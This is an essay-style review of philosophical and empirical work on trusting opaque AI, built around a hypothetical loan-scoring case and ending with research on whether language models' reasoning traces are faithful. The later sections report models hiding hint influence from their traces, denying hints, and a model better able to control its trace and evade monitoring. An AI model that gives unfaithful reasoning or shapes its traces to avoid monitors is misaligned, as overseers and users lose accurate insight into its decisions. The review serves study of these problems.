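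*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that preferring understandable systems is a "lethal prejudice". The charge compares the accuracy of systems, but patients receive decisions that doctors make with them. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that opacity prevents clinicians from testing an output against their own knowledge, and that patients' safety depends on how clinicians respond as well as on accuracy. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time and doctors catch none of its errors, while an understandable one is right 93% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors without wrongly overruling it. Patients would then get the right decision 96.5% of the time with the understandable system, compared with 95% with the opaque one. Whether doctors catch more errors when they can see a system's reasons has to be tested,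 so neither side can settle the dispute by comparing accuracy scores.

### When is it reasonable to believe an opaque system?

London's argument is about which systems hospitals should use. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe an opaque system's results. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and defend a view called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations:

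1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Evidence from outside an algorithm can show that it is such a process, even if nobody can follow its computations.
3. Therefore a doctor can be justified in believing the result of an opaque system.
4. Deciding what to do also involves weighing risks and values, which the result doesn't settle.
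5. Therefore a justified belief in the result is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient.

Developers can gather the evidence in the second premise in several ways. They can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on some simplification in the model, review past successes and failures, and ask experts for their assessment. A system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at a Copenhagen hospital. A bank should therefore be wary of a loan model that the developer tested on another lender's customers.

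Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would give doctors better grounds for belief. If one program produces a diagram of how another works, the doctor needs a reason to believe the program that produced the diagram. They also call this sort of transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it. Their position is more plausible if transparency is just one useful kind of evidence among others.

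They argue that a justified belief is not enough for action. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and even a perfectly reliable risk estimate wouldn't show which of them is right. Similarly, a bank with an accurate estimate that an applicant has an 8% chance of default must still decide whether to accept that risk.

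Durán and Jongsma think doctors remain accountable for how they use opaque AI systems, just as they are for how they use MRI scanners they don't fully understand. But some experts do understand MRI scanners, and a hospital can call them if a scanner goes wrong.

### Do we ask less of people?

Patients usually can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, so they rely on her qualifications and reputation. The cardiologist herself may not know exactly what made a scan look wrong. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are.

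Hill restates Zerilli and colleagues' argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* to oppose it. The premises in Hill's version are that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and that if they are, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Zerilli and colleagues are more guarded than this version suggests, since they agree that transparency and explainability are important.

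Psychologists offer some support for their diagnosis. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more explanation from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That might explain the demand, but it doesn't show that the demand is unreasonable. We could also respond by asking judges and recruiters for better explanations.

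The loan system is probably not as transparent as a person in the way that matters to the officer. Suppose a colleague had advised her to refuse the translator. She couldn't observe his reasoning, and the reasons he gave might not have been his real ones. But unlike with the scoring system, she could ask whether he had looked at the yearly total, and he could look again and change his mind.

Even if people and systems were equally opaque, opacity might matter more in a system. A colleague with a mistaken view of freelancers affects only the files he sees, while a faulty model can make the same mistake throughout the bank. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh) also argues that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in some situations.

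The double-standard argument is right that the bank should compare the system with its actual officers, not with ideal ones. If officers working alone would wrongly refuse even more freelancers, withdrawing the system because it is opaque would hurt the people the withdrawal was meant to protect. The bank can find that out only by measuring how often freelancers are wrongly refused with the system and by officers alone.

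### Being right by luck

A doctor who believes the output of a very reliable AI system may still not know that it is true. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues for this with the case of a doctor who believes an opaque system's correct prediction of a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. Such systems can malfunction, the doctor has no way to check this prediction, and a mistake could be very serious for the patient. The paper concludes that he was lucky to be right, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge.

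Philosophers often express this idea as a *safety condition*, which says that someone knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. A person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time doesn't know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked ten minutes later. The doctor might seem to satisfy this condition, because if his system is working well, perhaps his belief could not easily have been false.

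Schmidt and colleagues propose a more specific condition, Safety*, which concerns whether the belief could easily be false *relative to the doctor's perspective*. His evidence that the system is generally reliable doesn't help him distinguish this prediction from a malfunction. As far as he can tell, he could easily be wrong, so his belief isn't knowledge.

This may be too demanding. Doctors can't personally check a laboratory's blood results either, yet most of us would say they know a patient's potassium level after reading the report. A defender could answer that the laboratory can repeat the test with another method, whereas running the same model again would repeat its mistake. That seems to be a difference of degree. The argument is strongest when a decision is serious and nobody can check the result independently.

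It is also compatible with much of what Durán and Jongsma say, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge. A doctor who thinks a recurrence is likely could reasonably recommend extra scans, but he shouldn't treat the question as settled. The loan officer should be similarly careful about what she writes to applicants. She would be claiming more than she knows if she wrote "You would be unlikely to repay." She does know enough to write "Our system rated your application as high risk," but that is much less useful to the translator.

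### Whom do scientists trust when nobody understands the tool?

Members of a large research team can't check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted view that they therefore have to trust one another. Trust in her sense differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, for example by a colleague who fakes data. A climber merely relies on a rope, so if it snaps she is disappointed but not betrayed.

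Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists may depend on work they can't check only if they have good grounds to trust someone who can take responsibility for it.
2. They can depend on an instrument they don't understand if they can trust the people who do understand it, usually its designers.
3. Some AI systems are so fast and complex that no human being, including the developers, can know everything relevant about how they reach their results.
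4. Therefore nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how these systems work, and scientists who depend on them do so blindly.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science fits with the need for trust. By "blind" she doesn't mean untested. She describes how Tom Brown and colleagues designed a colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the scene. Developers now know about this weakness and can allow for it. Scientists would also notice if a system called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake.

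Reliability also doesn't settle the value judgements in a classification. How readily someone sorting scans should count a doubtful shadow as a tumour depends partly on whether missing a tumour is worse than alarming a healthy person. A scientist can defend her choice to her colleagues, but if training has effectively fixed that choice in a model, there may be nobody who can defend it. Koskinen doesn't object to using opaque systems to suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify independently. This is much like an officer rereading a file because of an unexplained warning.

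Uwe Peters criticised this argument in a commentary and has since answered Koskinen's reply. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust between responsible people but denies that opaque AI prevents it. His main objection is that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, her training and her record of accuracy, but nobody can be sure which features actually influenced her. If trust required complete knowledge of how she reached her conclusion, no scientist could be trusted. Peters thinks that if trust requires only reasons others can assess, developers can sometimes provide those for an AI by estimating how much each feature contributed to an output, then hiding a feature to see whether performance drops.

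Koskinen, as quoted by Peters, answers that there is "no parity" between the two cases. Someone has to be able to describe the basis of the classifications on request and explain the criteria for individual ones. In her view, analyzing an AI's output afterward doesn't let others check whether its choices were morally and socially acceptable. In her original paper, she explains that human opacity is less troubling in science because a scientist justifies a claim with public evidence, which others can examine without knowing how the scientist thought of it. A claim from an opaque system may have no such independent justification. Peters replies that existing tools can help developers see whether characteristics such as race or gender unduly affected a result.

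He also worries that Koskinen's view lets developers avoid responsibility by saying their systems are opaque. She replies that they can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for creating tools that they can't vouch for in the informed way that science requires. Peters insists that they are also responsible for how the systems work, because they choose the training data and can test and retrain the model. Koskinen's reply does seem to answer the worry about avoiding responsibility, since developers can be blameworthy for releasing a system they don't understand.

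After four papers, Koskinen and Peters still disagree on the main question of how much someone must be able to say about the basis of a classification before others can trust it. Koskinen wants the criteria, while Peters will accept a well-tested approximation of them. Peters also thinks that trust comes in degrees, so some AI-based research may deserve less of it than research by people alone. That seems to describe how people treat evidence better than an all-or-nothing view of trust does, but it doesn't answer Koskinen's question about who can defend the value judgements.

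They are closer on track records, and neither would be satisfied with the loan system's 94% alone. Peters denies that he ever considered reliability sufficient. He also asks for expert validation, continued monitoring, and explanations that are understandable and faithful enough for the purpose.

### Handling a system like a dog

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that soldiers should see themselves as handlers, not users, of opaque AI systems. Dog handlers can't inspect their dogs' minds, but they still have to decide when to let the dogs off the leash. The police-dog comparison in the debate about Nyholm concerned who answers for harm. Wood is also interested in how a handler learns when a dog or a machine is likely to go wrong.

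Wood thinks familiarity contributes more to trust than explanation does. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Tank commanders can feel that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can identify the problem. To develop that feeling for an AI system, handlers should take part in its training, learn about the data, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. They also decide whether to use it in the field, help technicians find out what went wrong afterwards, and have some say in retraining. Wood holds them responsible for what the system does, because allowing for its mistakes is part of their job. He accepts that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well, but warns that they can also create a false sense of security.

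Wood distinguishes several meanings of trust. A targeting system that always hits enemy vehicles is capable and reliable, but it isn't ethical if it ignores nearby civilians. A track record therefore depends on what the testers decided to count. The bank's 94% measures how well the model predicts default, not whether it treats applicants fairly.

He acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. Many weapons may run the same software, so one fault can spread much further than one dog's mistake. Machines don't panic, but they can fail because of bad or deliberately corrupted data. He also thinks armies should discourage soldiers from developing some of the affection for machines that they feel for dogs, and cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

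Updates also weaken the analogy. Dogs usually change gradually, and their handlers are there to see it, whereas an update can make an officer's knowledge of a system out of date overnight. Including handlers in retraining could work for a military unit with its own system, but it is hard to see how a developer could include every officer at every bank it supplies. The bank should at least let officers try a new version before holding them responsible for that version's mistakes.

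Unfamiliar cases are harder still. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) identifies two important purposes that opacity can undermine, one of which is ensuring that a model works beyond the data it learned from. Wood says nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a novel environment, and that a good handler knows this. But the handler also has to recognise that the environment is novel. A dog often shows that it is nervous, while the loan system gives the self-employed translator a score that looks like anyone else's. She doesn't seem unusual to the officer either, because she is unusual only compared with the training records, which the officer has never seen.

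The officer also gets much less feedback than a dog handler. A handler sees when his dog bites the wrong person, but the officer doesn't find out when a refusal was wrong. After a year she may feel she knows the system well, although she has learned almost nothing about that kind of mistake.

Wood says you can't buy a trained dog and expect it to listen to you. The bank bought a finished model and gave it to officers who had no part in training it. By Wood's standard, the officers lack the preparation that would make it fair to hold them responsible as handlers.

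### How 94% can hide a pattern

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 500 of them are self-employed, and officers follow every recommendation. With these invented figures, the system is still right 94% of the time:

| | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Correct recommendations | 9,120 (96%) | 280 (56%) | 9,400 (94%) |
| Refused among those who would have repaid | 140 of 7,900 | 200 of 380 | 340 of 8,280 |
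| Repaid among approved loans | 7,760 of 8,000 (97%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 7,940 of 8,200 (97%) |

The system refuses more than half of the self-employed applicants who would have repaid, compared with fewer than 2% of the employees who would have. The bank's accounts don't show this because they cover only approved loans, of which 90% were repaid among the self-employed and 97% among employees. A manager who saw only those two figures might decide that the system was too generous to the self-employed.

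The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of people the system would refuse, although some would default. A cheaper but less conclusive check would be to have experienced officers review a sample of refused applications without seeing the scores. With either method, someone has to think of checking the self-employed separately. An explanation that included uneven monthly deposits would suggest which group to examine, and the bank could then measure how often the model was wrong about those applicants. So explanations can help the bank build a better track record, even if it ultimately relies on the record.

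The officer also needs to know how often the system is right *when she disagrees with it*, which its average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose officers assess all 10,000 files before seeing the scores, and they disagree with the system about 1,000 of them. The system could be right in 8,900 of the 9,000 cases where they agree and in only 500 of the others. Its overall accuracy would still be 94%, but when an officer disagreed with it, she would do no better by following it than by keeping to her own judgement.

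If the bank has told the officer only that the system is right 94% of the time, she isn't to blame for missing the pattern, and it is reasonable for her to trust the system in ordinary cases. But she could be to blame for assuming it is 94% likely to be right about the translator when the file gives her good reason to doubt it. She would be more to blame if she had the figures for self-employed applicants and still refused the application without examining the tax returns. If her manager had those figures and never passed them on, the manager would bear most of the blame for her misplaced confidence.

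## Do an AI's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

An explanation that mentioned uneven monthly deposits would have helped the bank find the fault in its model, but only if it was *faithful*, meaning that it described what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still read well and fit the file, and the officer usually can't tell by reading it. How much she should trust an explanation depends partly on where it came from.

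### Four ways to inspect a system

*Feature-attribution methods* estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. Two common ones are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the translator's file, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the translator's score and an average score, and divides it among the items in her file. The officer might see that uneven deposits added nine points to the translator's risk score, but he or she wouldn't learn why the model raises the score for uneven deposits. The estimate could also be wrong, though the developer can check it by evening out the deposits and running the model again.

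A *model simple enough to read*, such as a ten-item scorecard, needs no separate explanation, because the officer reads the actual calculation. The card doesn't show whether the points are sensible. A scorecard fitted to the same loan records might penalise freelancers just as much, but anyone who read it could see the penalty.

Language models write their *reasoning traces*, also called chains of thought, in ordinary language, so the officer can read them without training. Users of current AI systems usually have no other view of how the system reached an answer.

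Researchers can also study a model's *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers inside it while it works. This takes access to the model and a lot of expertise, so it is more useful to developers and outside investigators than to loan officers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

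The bank's scoring model isn't a language model and writes no trace. If the loan agent gives a reason for the score, it is guessing about another program, and its guess may be worse than a model's account of its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers were better guides to their behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

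Suppose the bank therefore replaces the scoring model with a language model that reads each file, writes a reasoning trace and recommends a decision. The officer now has the model's stated reasons for its recommendation, but the model may have reached it in some other way.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily compare a trace with what happened inside the model. Instead, they introduce something that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it:

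1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave reasons for whichever answer the model had picked and never mentioned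 the order of the options.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long traces before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the officer shouldn't assume a longer trace is more faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases where a model denied seeing any hint while giving the hinted answer.

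In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 498 questions, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader. The criterion can change the rate a great deal. For hints about an expert's opinion, one of his methods checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint and gave a rate of 53.9%. The other began by searching for words such as "professor", counted any match, and gave 97.3%.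 It would therefore count a trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

Traces acknowledged hints about the model's supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%) and hints about unauthorised access to the answer key most often (79.4%). If a colleague at the bank has written "looks weak to me" in the translator's file, the note may influence the recommendation without appearing in the trace.

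Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Trace mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
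| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

An officer who reads only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the trace includes. She may not be able to read the whole trace, because commercial chat products often show users only a summary. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain why developers might withhold the full trace. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, access to unsummarised traces. That would help someone audit the bank's system, but the officer would still be reading the summary. Young didn't test summaries, but a summary could also leave out the decisive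 remark.

### Does leaving something out make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model does many calculations at once, so any short account of them has to leave some out. A trace might omit the hint and still include other steps that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this mainly on three small models. At least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful under the hint test. The researchers then replaced those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the models had been using the text even though it didn't mention the hint. They also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at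 least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in hidden labels or visual marks.

This is a good objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it is less reassuring to the officer, who reads one trace rather than 16. If that trace lists three real influences and omits the uneven deposits, each item is accurate, but she may conclude that nothing else mattered. Whether an omission misleads her depends on whether the missing item would have changed her mind.

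The hint test is also artificial, since loan files don't usually contain planted answers. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One warning sign was a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions, such as yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did better but still weren't entirely faithful.

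Mayne and colleagues took a different approach. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or an employee would soon leave. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a person who differed in one or two respects, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

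(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 6 of the 20 errors per 100 predictions, or 30%. The actual reduction ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, but most of the errors remained. Results were similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

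Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: every predictor that read them got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

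On the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models are mostly poor at describing how they use the most relevant facts, and aren't hiding social bias. This somewhat eases the worry about hidden bias, but the problem in the translator's case is her occupation, and misleading explanations were more common when occupations differed.

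### Useful evidence or an explanation?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that traces are worth reading although they are incomplete. They give two reasons why a trace may reveal how a model reached its answer. The first, *necessity*, is that a language model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps internally before it produces the next piece of text. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. The second, *propensity*, is that a model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to.

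Korbak and colleagues are interested mainly in automated systems that read traces for signs of misconduct. Such a system can be useful even if it misses some cases, but the officer wants to know why the model recommended refusing this applicant. The argument from necessity may not help her much either, since a model might assess a loan file without any written steps. She would then be relying on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust.

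Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning traces shouldn't count as explanations without further checks. They call a trace faithful only if it is sound, contains steps that affected the answer, and includes all the relevant causes. If replacing a step with its opposite doesn't change the answer, that step isn't a reason for it. They also describe "silent" corrections. For example, a model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Something outside the written reasoning must have produced the 13.

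They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on these traces treated them as a way to interpret models. They still think traces are useful for communication and for solving hard problems, so they disagree with Korbak and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups accept that traces can omit important causes, and they disagree mostly about what someone may do with a trace before checking it. It seems reasonable for the officer to use the trace as a list of things to look up in the file, but not to cite it as the reason for the recommendation.

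Korbak and colleagues also warn that training a model to write acceptable traces could make the traces less faithful. They therefore don't take a position on whether developers should show traces to users, who might pressure developers to make the traces look safe. A bank that chose a system because its reasons read well would add to that pressure.

### What the 2026 models add

*Monitorability* is how well a human or automated reader can use a trace to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol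 to violate security and safety restrictions, and that it found no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary text.

These results don't show that Astra would give a loan officer false reasons, since nobody at the bank would ask it to deceive her. Two other findings that Davies and Bearman take from OpenAI's longer report on Astra are more relevant to her. Astra can do many more tasks without any trace, and its traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. A model that can do more without writing a trace relies less often on the text that the officer reads.

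Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Google DeepMind says the traces of Gemini 4 Argon are harder to monitor than those of past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Traces may become even harder to monitor if developers adopt designs that do more of the reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses such a design, though OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. Fortune also reported that some safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

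OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents one possible way, a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It measures how patterns inside a model affect its later output, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Gurnee and colleagues call this set of concepts the *J-space*. Once "France" is active there, for instance, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent.

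An investigator might use the lens to see whether a concept such as "self-employed" was active while the model wrote about something else. Its activity alone wouldn't prove that the concept affected the recommendation, so the investigator would have to alter the pattern and see whether the result changed. Failing to find the concept wouldn't rule out its influence either. Anthropic, where the researchers work, says that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. A learned association between uneven deposits and default might also operate outside the J-space.

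### An officer with the wrong reason

Suppose the bank's new system recommends refusing the translator a loan, and the reason given in the trace is that most of her income comes from one client whose contract ends in March. The officer confirms this in her file and refuses the loan. But the recommendation was actually caused by her uneven deposits. The model would have approved an employee whose job ended in the same month.

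This officer has a false belief about why the system recommended refusal. That can be worse than having no explanation, because an officer who sees only a score knows that she doesn't know the system's reasons. In Baum and colleagues' hiring example, Herbert became suspicious because the explanation included April's university, hobbies and postcode. If it had listed her lack of management experience instead, he would have had no reason to look for racial bias.

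The misinformed officer seems less blameworthy for missing the real fault, provided she had good reason to trust the trace. We don't usually blame a driver who follows a wrong road sign. She also took more care than someone who accepts a score without an explanation, because she checked the stated reason against the file.

She would have less excuse if the file contradicted the stated reason, for example by showing that the contract ran for another two years. She would also have less excuse if the bank had warned her that traces can be unfaithful, but only if she had time to act on the warning. Such a warning protects the bank more than it helps her if she has ten minutes and no way to test the explanation.

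Whether the reason is faithful may not matter if it is a good one. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar view about medicine. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases and then explain it with textbook knowledge, and the explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. Likewise, the officer could decide for herself that depending on one client is too risky. Her decision would then rest on her own judgement, however the recommendation was produced.

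That defence is fair for some decisions, but it doesn't work well for this one. The translator meets every condition in the lending policy, so the officer would need to explain why a further condition, which the bank doesn't apply to employees, should count against her. An officer who sees one file at a time can't easily notice this difference, but the bank could change the occupation in a set of files and compare the recommendations. If the bank displayed the trace as "the reason for this recommendation" without running such a test, it would bear much of the blame for misinforming the officer.

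The false reason can harm the translator again. If the refusal letter cites her dependence on one client, she may spend months finding a second, reapply, and receive another refusal because her deposits are still uneven. A letter with no reason would be frustrating, but it wouldn't lead her to work on the wrong problem.

Barez and colleagues point out that people also give sincere but false accounts of their choices. In a well-known example that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Turpin's models similarly favoured an answer because of its position and then defended it on other grounds.

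If a human colleague had advised refusing the translator and sincerely given the wrong reason, the officer would have much the same excuse as she has with the trace. But the colleague might be to blame for not examining his own prejudice. If the model can't be blamed, the only people left to blame are those who built, chose or used it.

The officer can rationalise too. She may already have been uneasy about freelancers, and sincerely adopted the trace's respectable reason as her own. If so, she is more to blame than if the trace had only misled her, because she could have asked herself whether she would refuse an employee whose contract ended in March.

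## Does seeing the AI's reasoning help people judge when to rely on it?

An officer who knows why the system recommended refusing the translator can still make the wrong decision. Knowing the reasons improves her decisions only if she then follows the system more often when it is right, or overrules it more often when it is wrong. In many experiments, people who saw an explanation simply agreed with the system more.

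### When does a team beat its AI?

Suppose a loan system less accurate than the 94% one gives the right recommendation for 80 of every 100 applications. The officer overrules 10% of the right recommendations, which adds 8 errors, and 50% of the wrong ones, which corrects 10. Together they get 82 decisions right, two more than the system would alone.

For any yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of right recommendations that the person overrules, and *w* the share of wrong recommendations that she overrules. Then:

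team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The team beats the AI alone only if (1 − a)w is greater than ar, meaning the officer overrules more wrong recommendations than right ones. The formula works for yes-or-no decisions because overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. If she were setting the size of the loan, she could replace one wrong figure with another.

Now suppose the bank adds an explanation. It could make every recommendation more persuasive, or it could make the system's errors easier to detect:

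| | Right recommendations overruled (r) | Wrong recommendations overruled (w) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Persuasive explanation | 2% | 15% | 81.4% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 10% | 70% | 86% |

The persuasive explanation barely changes how many mistakes the team makes, but it changes who suffers from them. Without it, the system's errors account for 10 of the team's 18 mistakes per 100 applications. With it, they account for 17 of 18.6. If the system's errors fall mostly on self-employed people, nearly all of the team's mistakes will follow that pattern.

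The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for an officer to improve on it. If the system is right half the time, she only has to overrule a larger share of its wrong recommendations than of its right ones. At 80% accuracy, the share of wrong recommendations she overrules has to be more than four times the share of right ones, and at 94%, almost sixteen times. If she overrules 3% of the right recommendations from a 94% accurate system, she must also overrule 47% of the wrong ones to match its accuracy.

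Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a team does better than either the person or the AI would alone.

### What a machine teammate should display

Military researchers have worked on what an agent should show the person who supervises it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels, known as the SAT model. It builds on an older account of situation awareness, on which people perceive what is around them, understand it, and predict what will happen next. The levels describe the information an agent should provide:

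- *Level 1* is what the agent is doing, including its goals and plans. The loan agent might display "Assessing affordability from twelve monthly deposits."
- *Level 2* is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as "Uneven deposits raise the risk of default."
- *Level 3* is what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is, such as "18% chance of default, but few similar borrowers in the records."

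The level 3 message would probably have helped the officer most with the translator's application. But the developer would first have had to build in a way to detect that borrowers like the translator were rare.

Experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles mostly favour fuller displays. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, participants sent vehicles on missions with help from an agent that recommended a main plan and a backup. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display covered more levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times didn't increase.

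*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews this experiment and several others. When Stowers and colleagues repeated it with a separate display of the agent's uncertainty, participants again performed best with the most information but took longer to decide. Another experiment used a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its future state better and trusted it more when they could see its projections as well as its reasons. Showing its uncertainty too didn't help further, and workload was about the same with every display. That experiment measured how well people understood the robot, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

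Later vehicle experiments measured correct use more directly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people accepted or rejected the advice of a system that was right 75% of the time. They used it more accurately when the display also showed its calculations and projections, but information about its confidence didn't improve their accuracy. Transparency seems to help modestly in this kind of task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* puts the effect in its researchers' earlier studies at 0.43 standard deviations, which they describe as small to medium.

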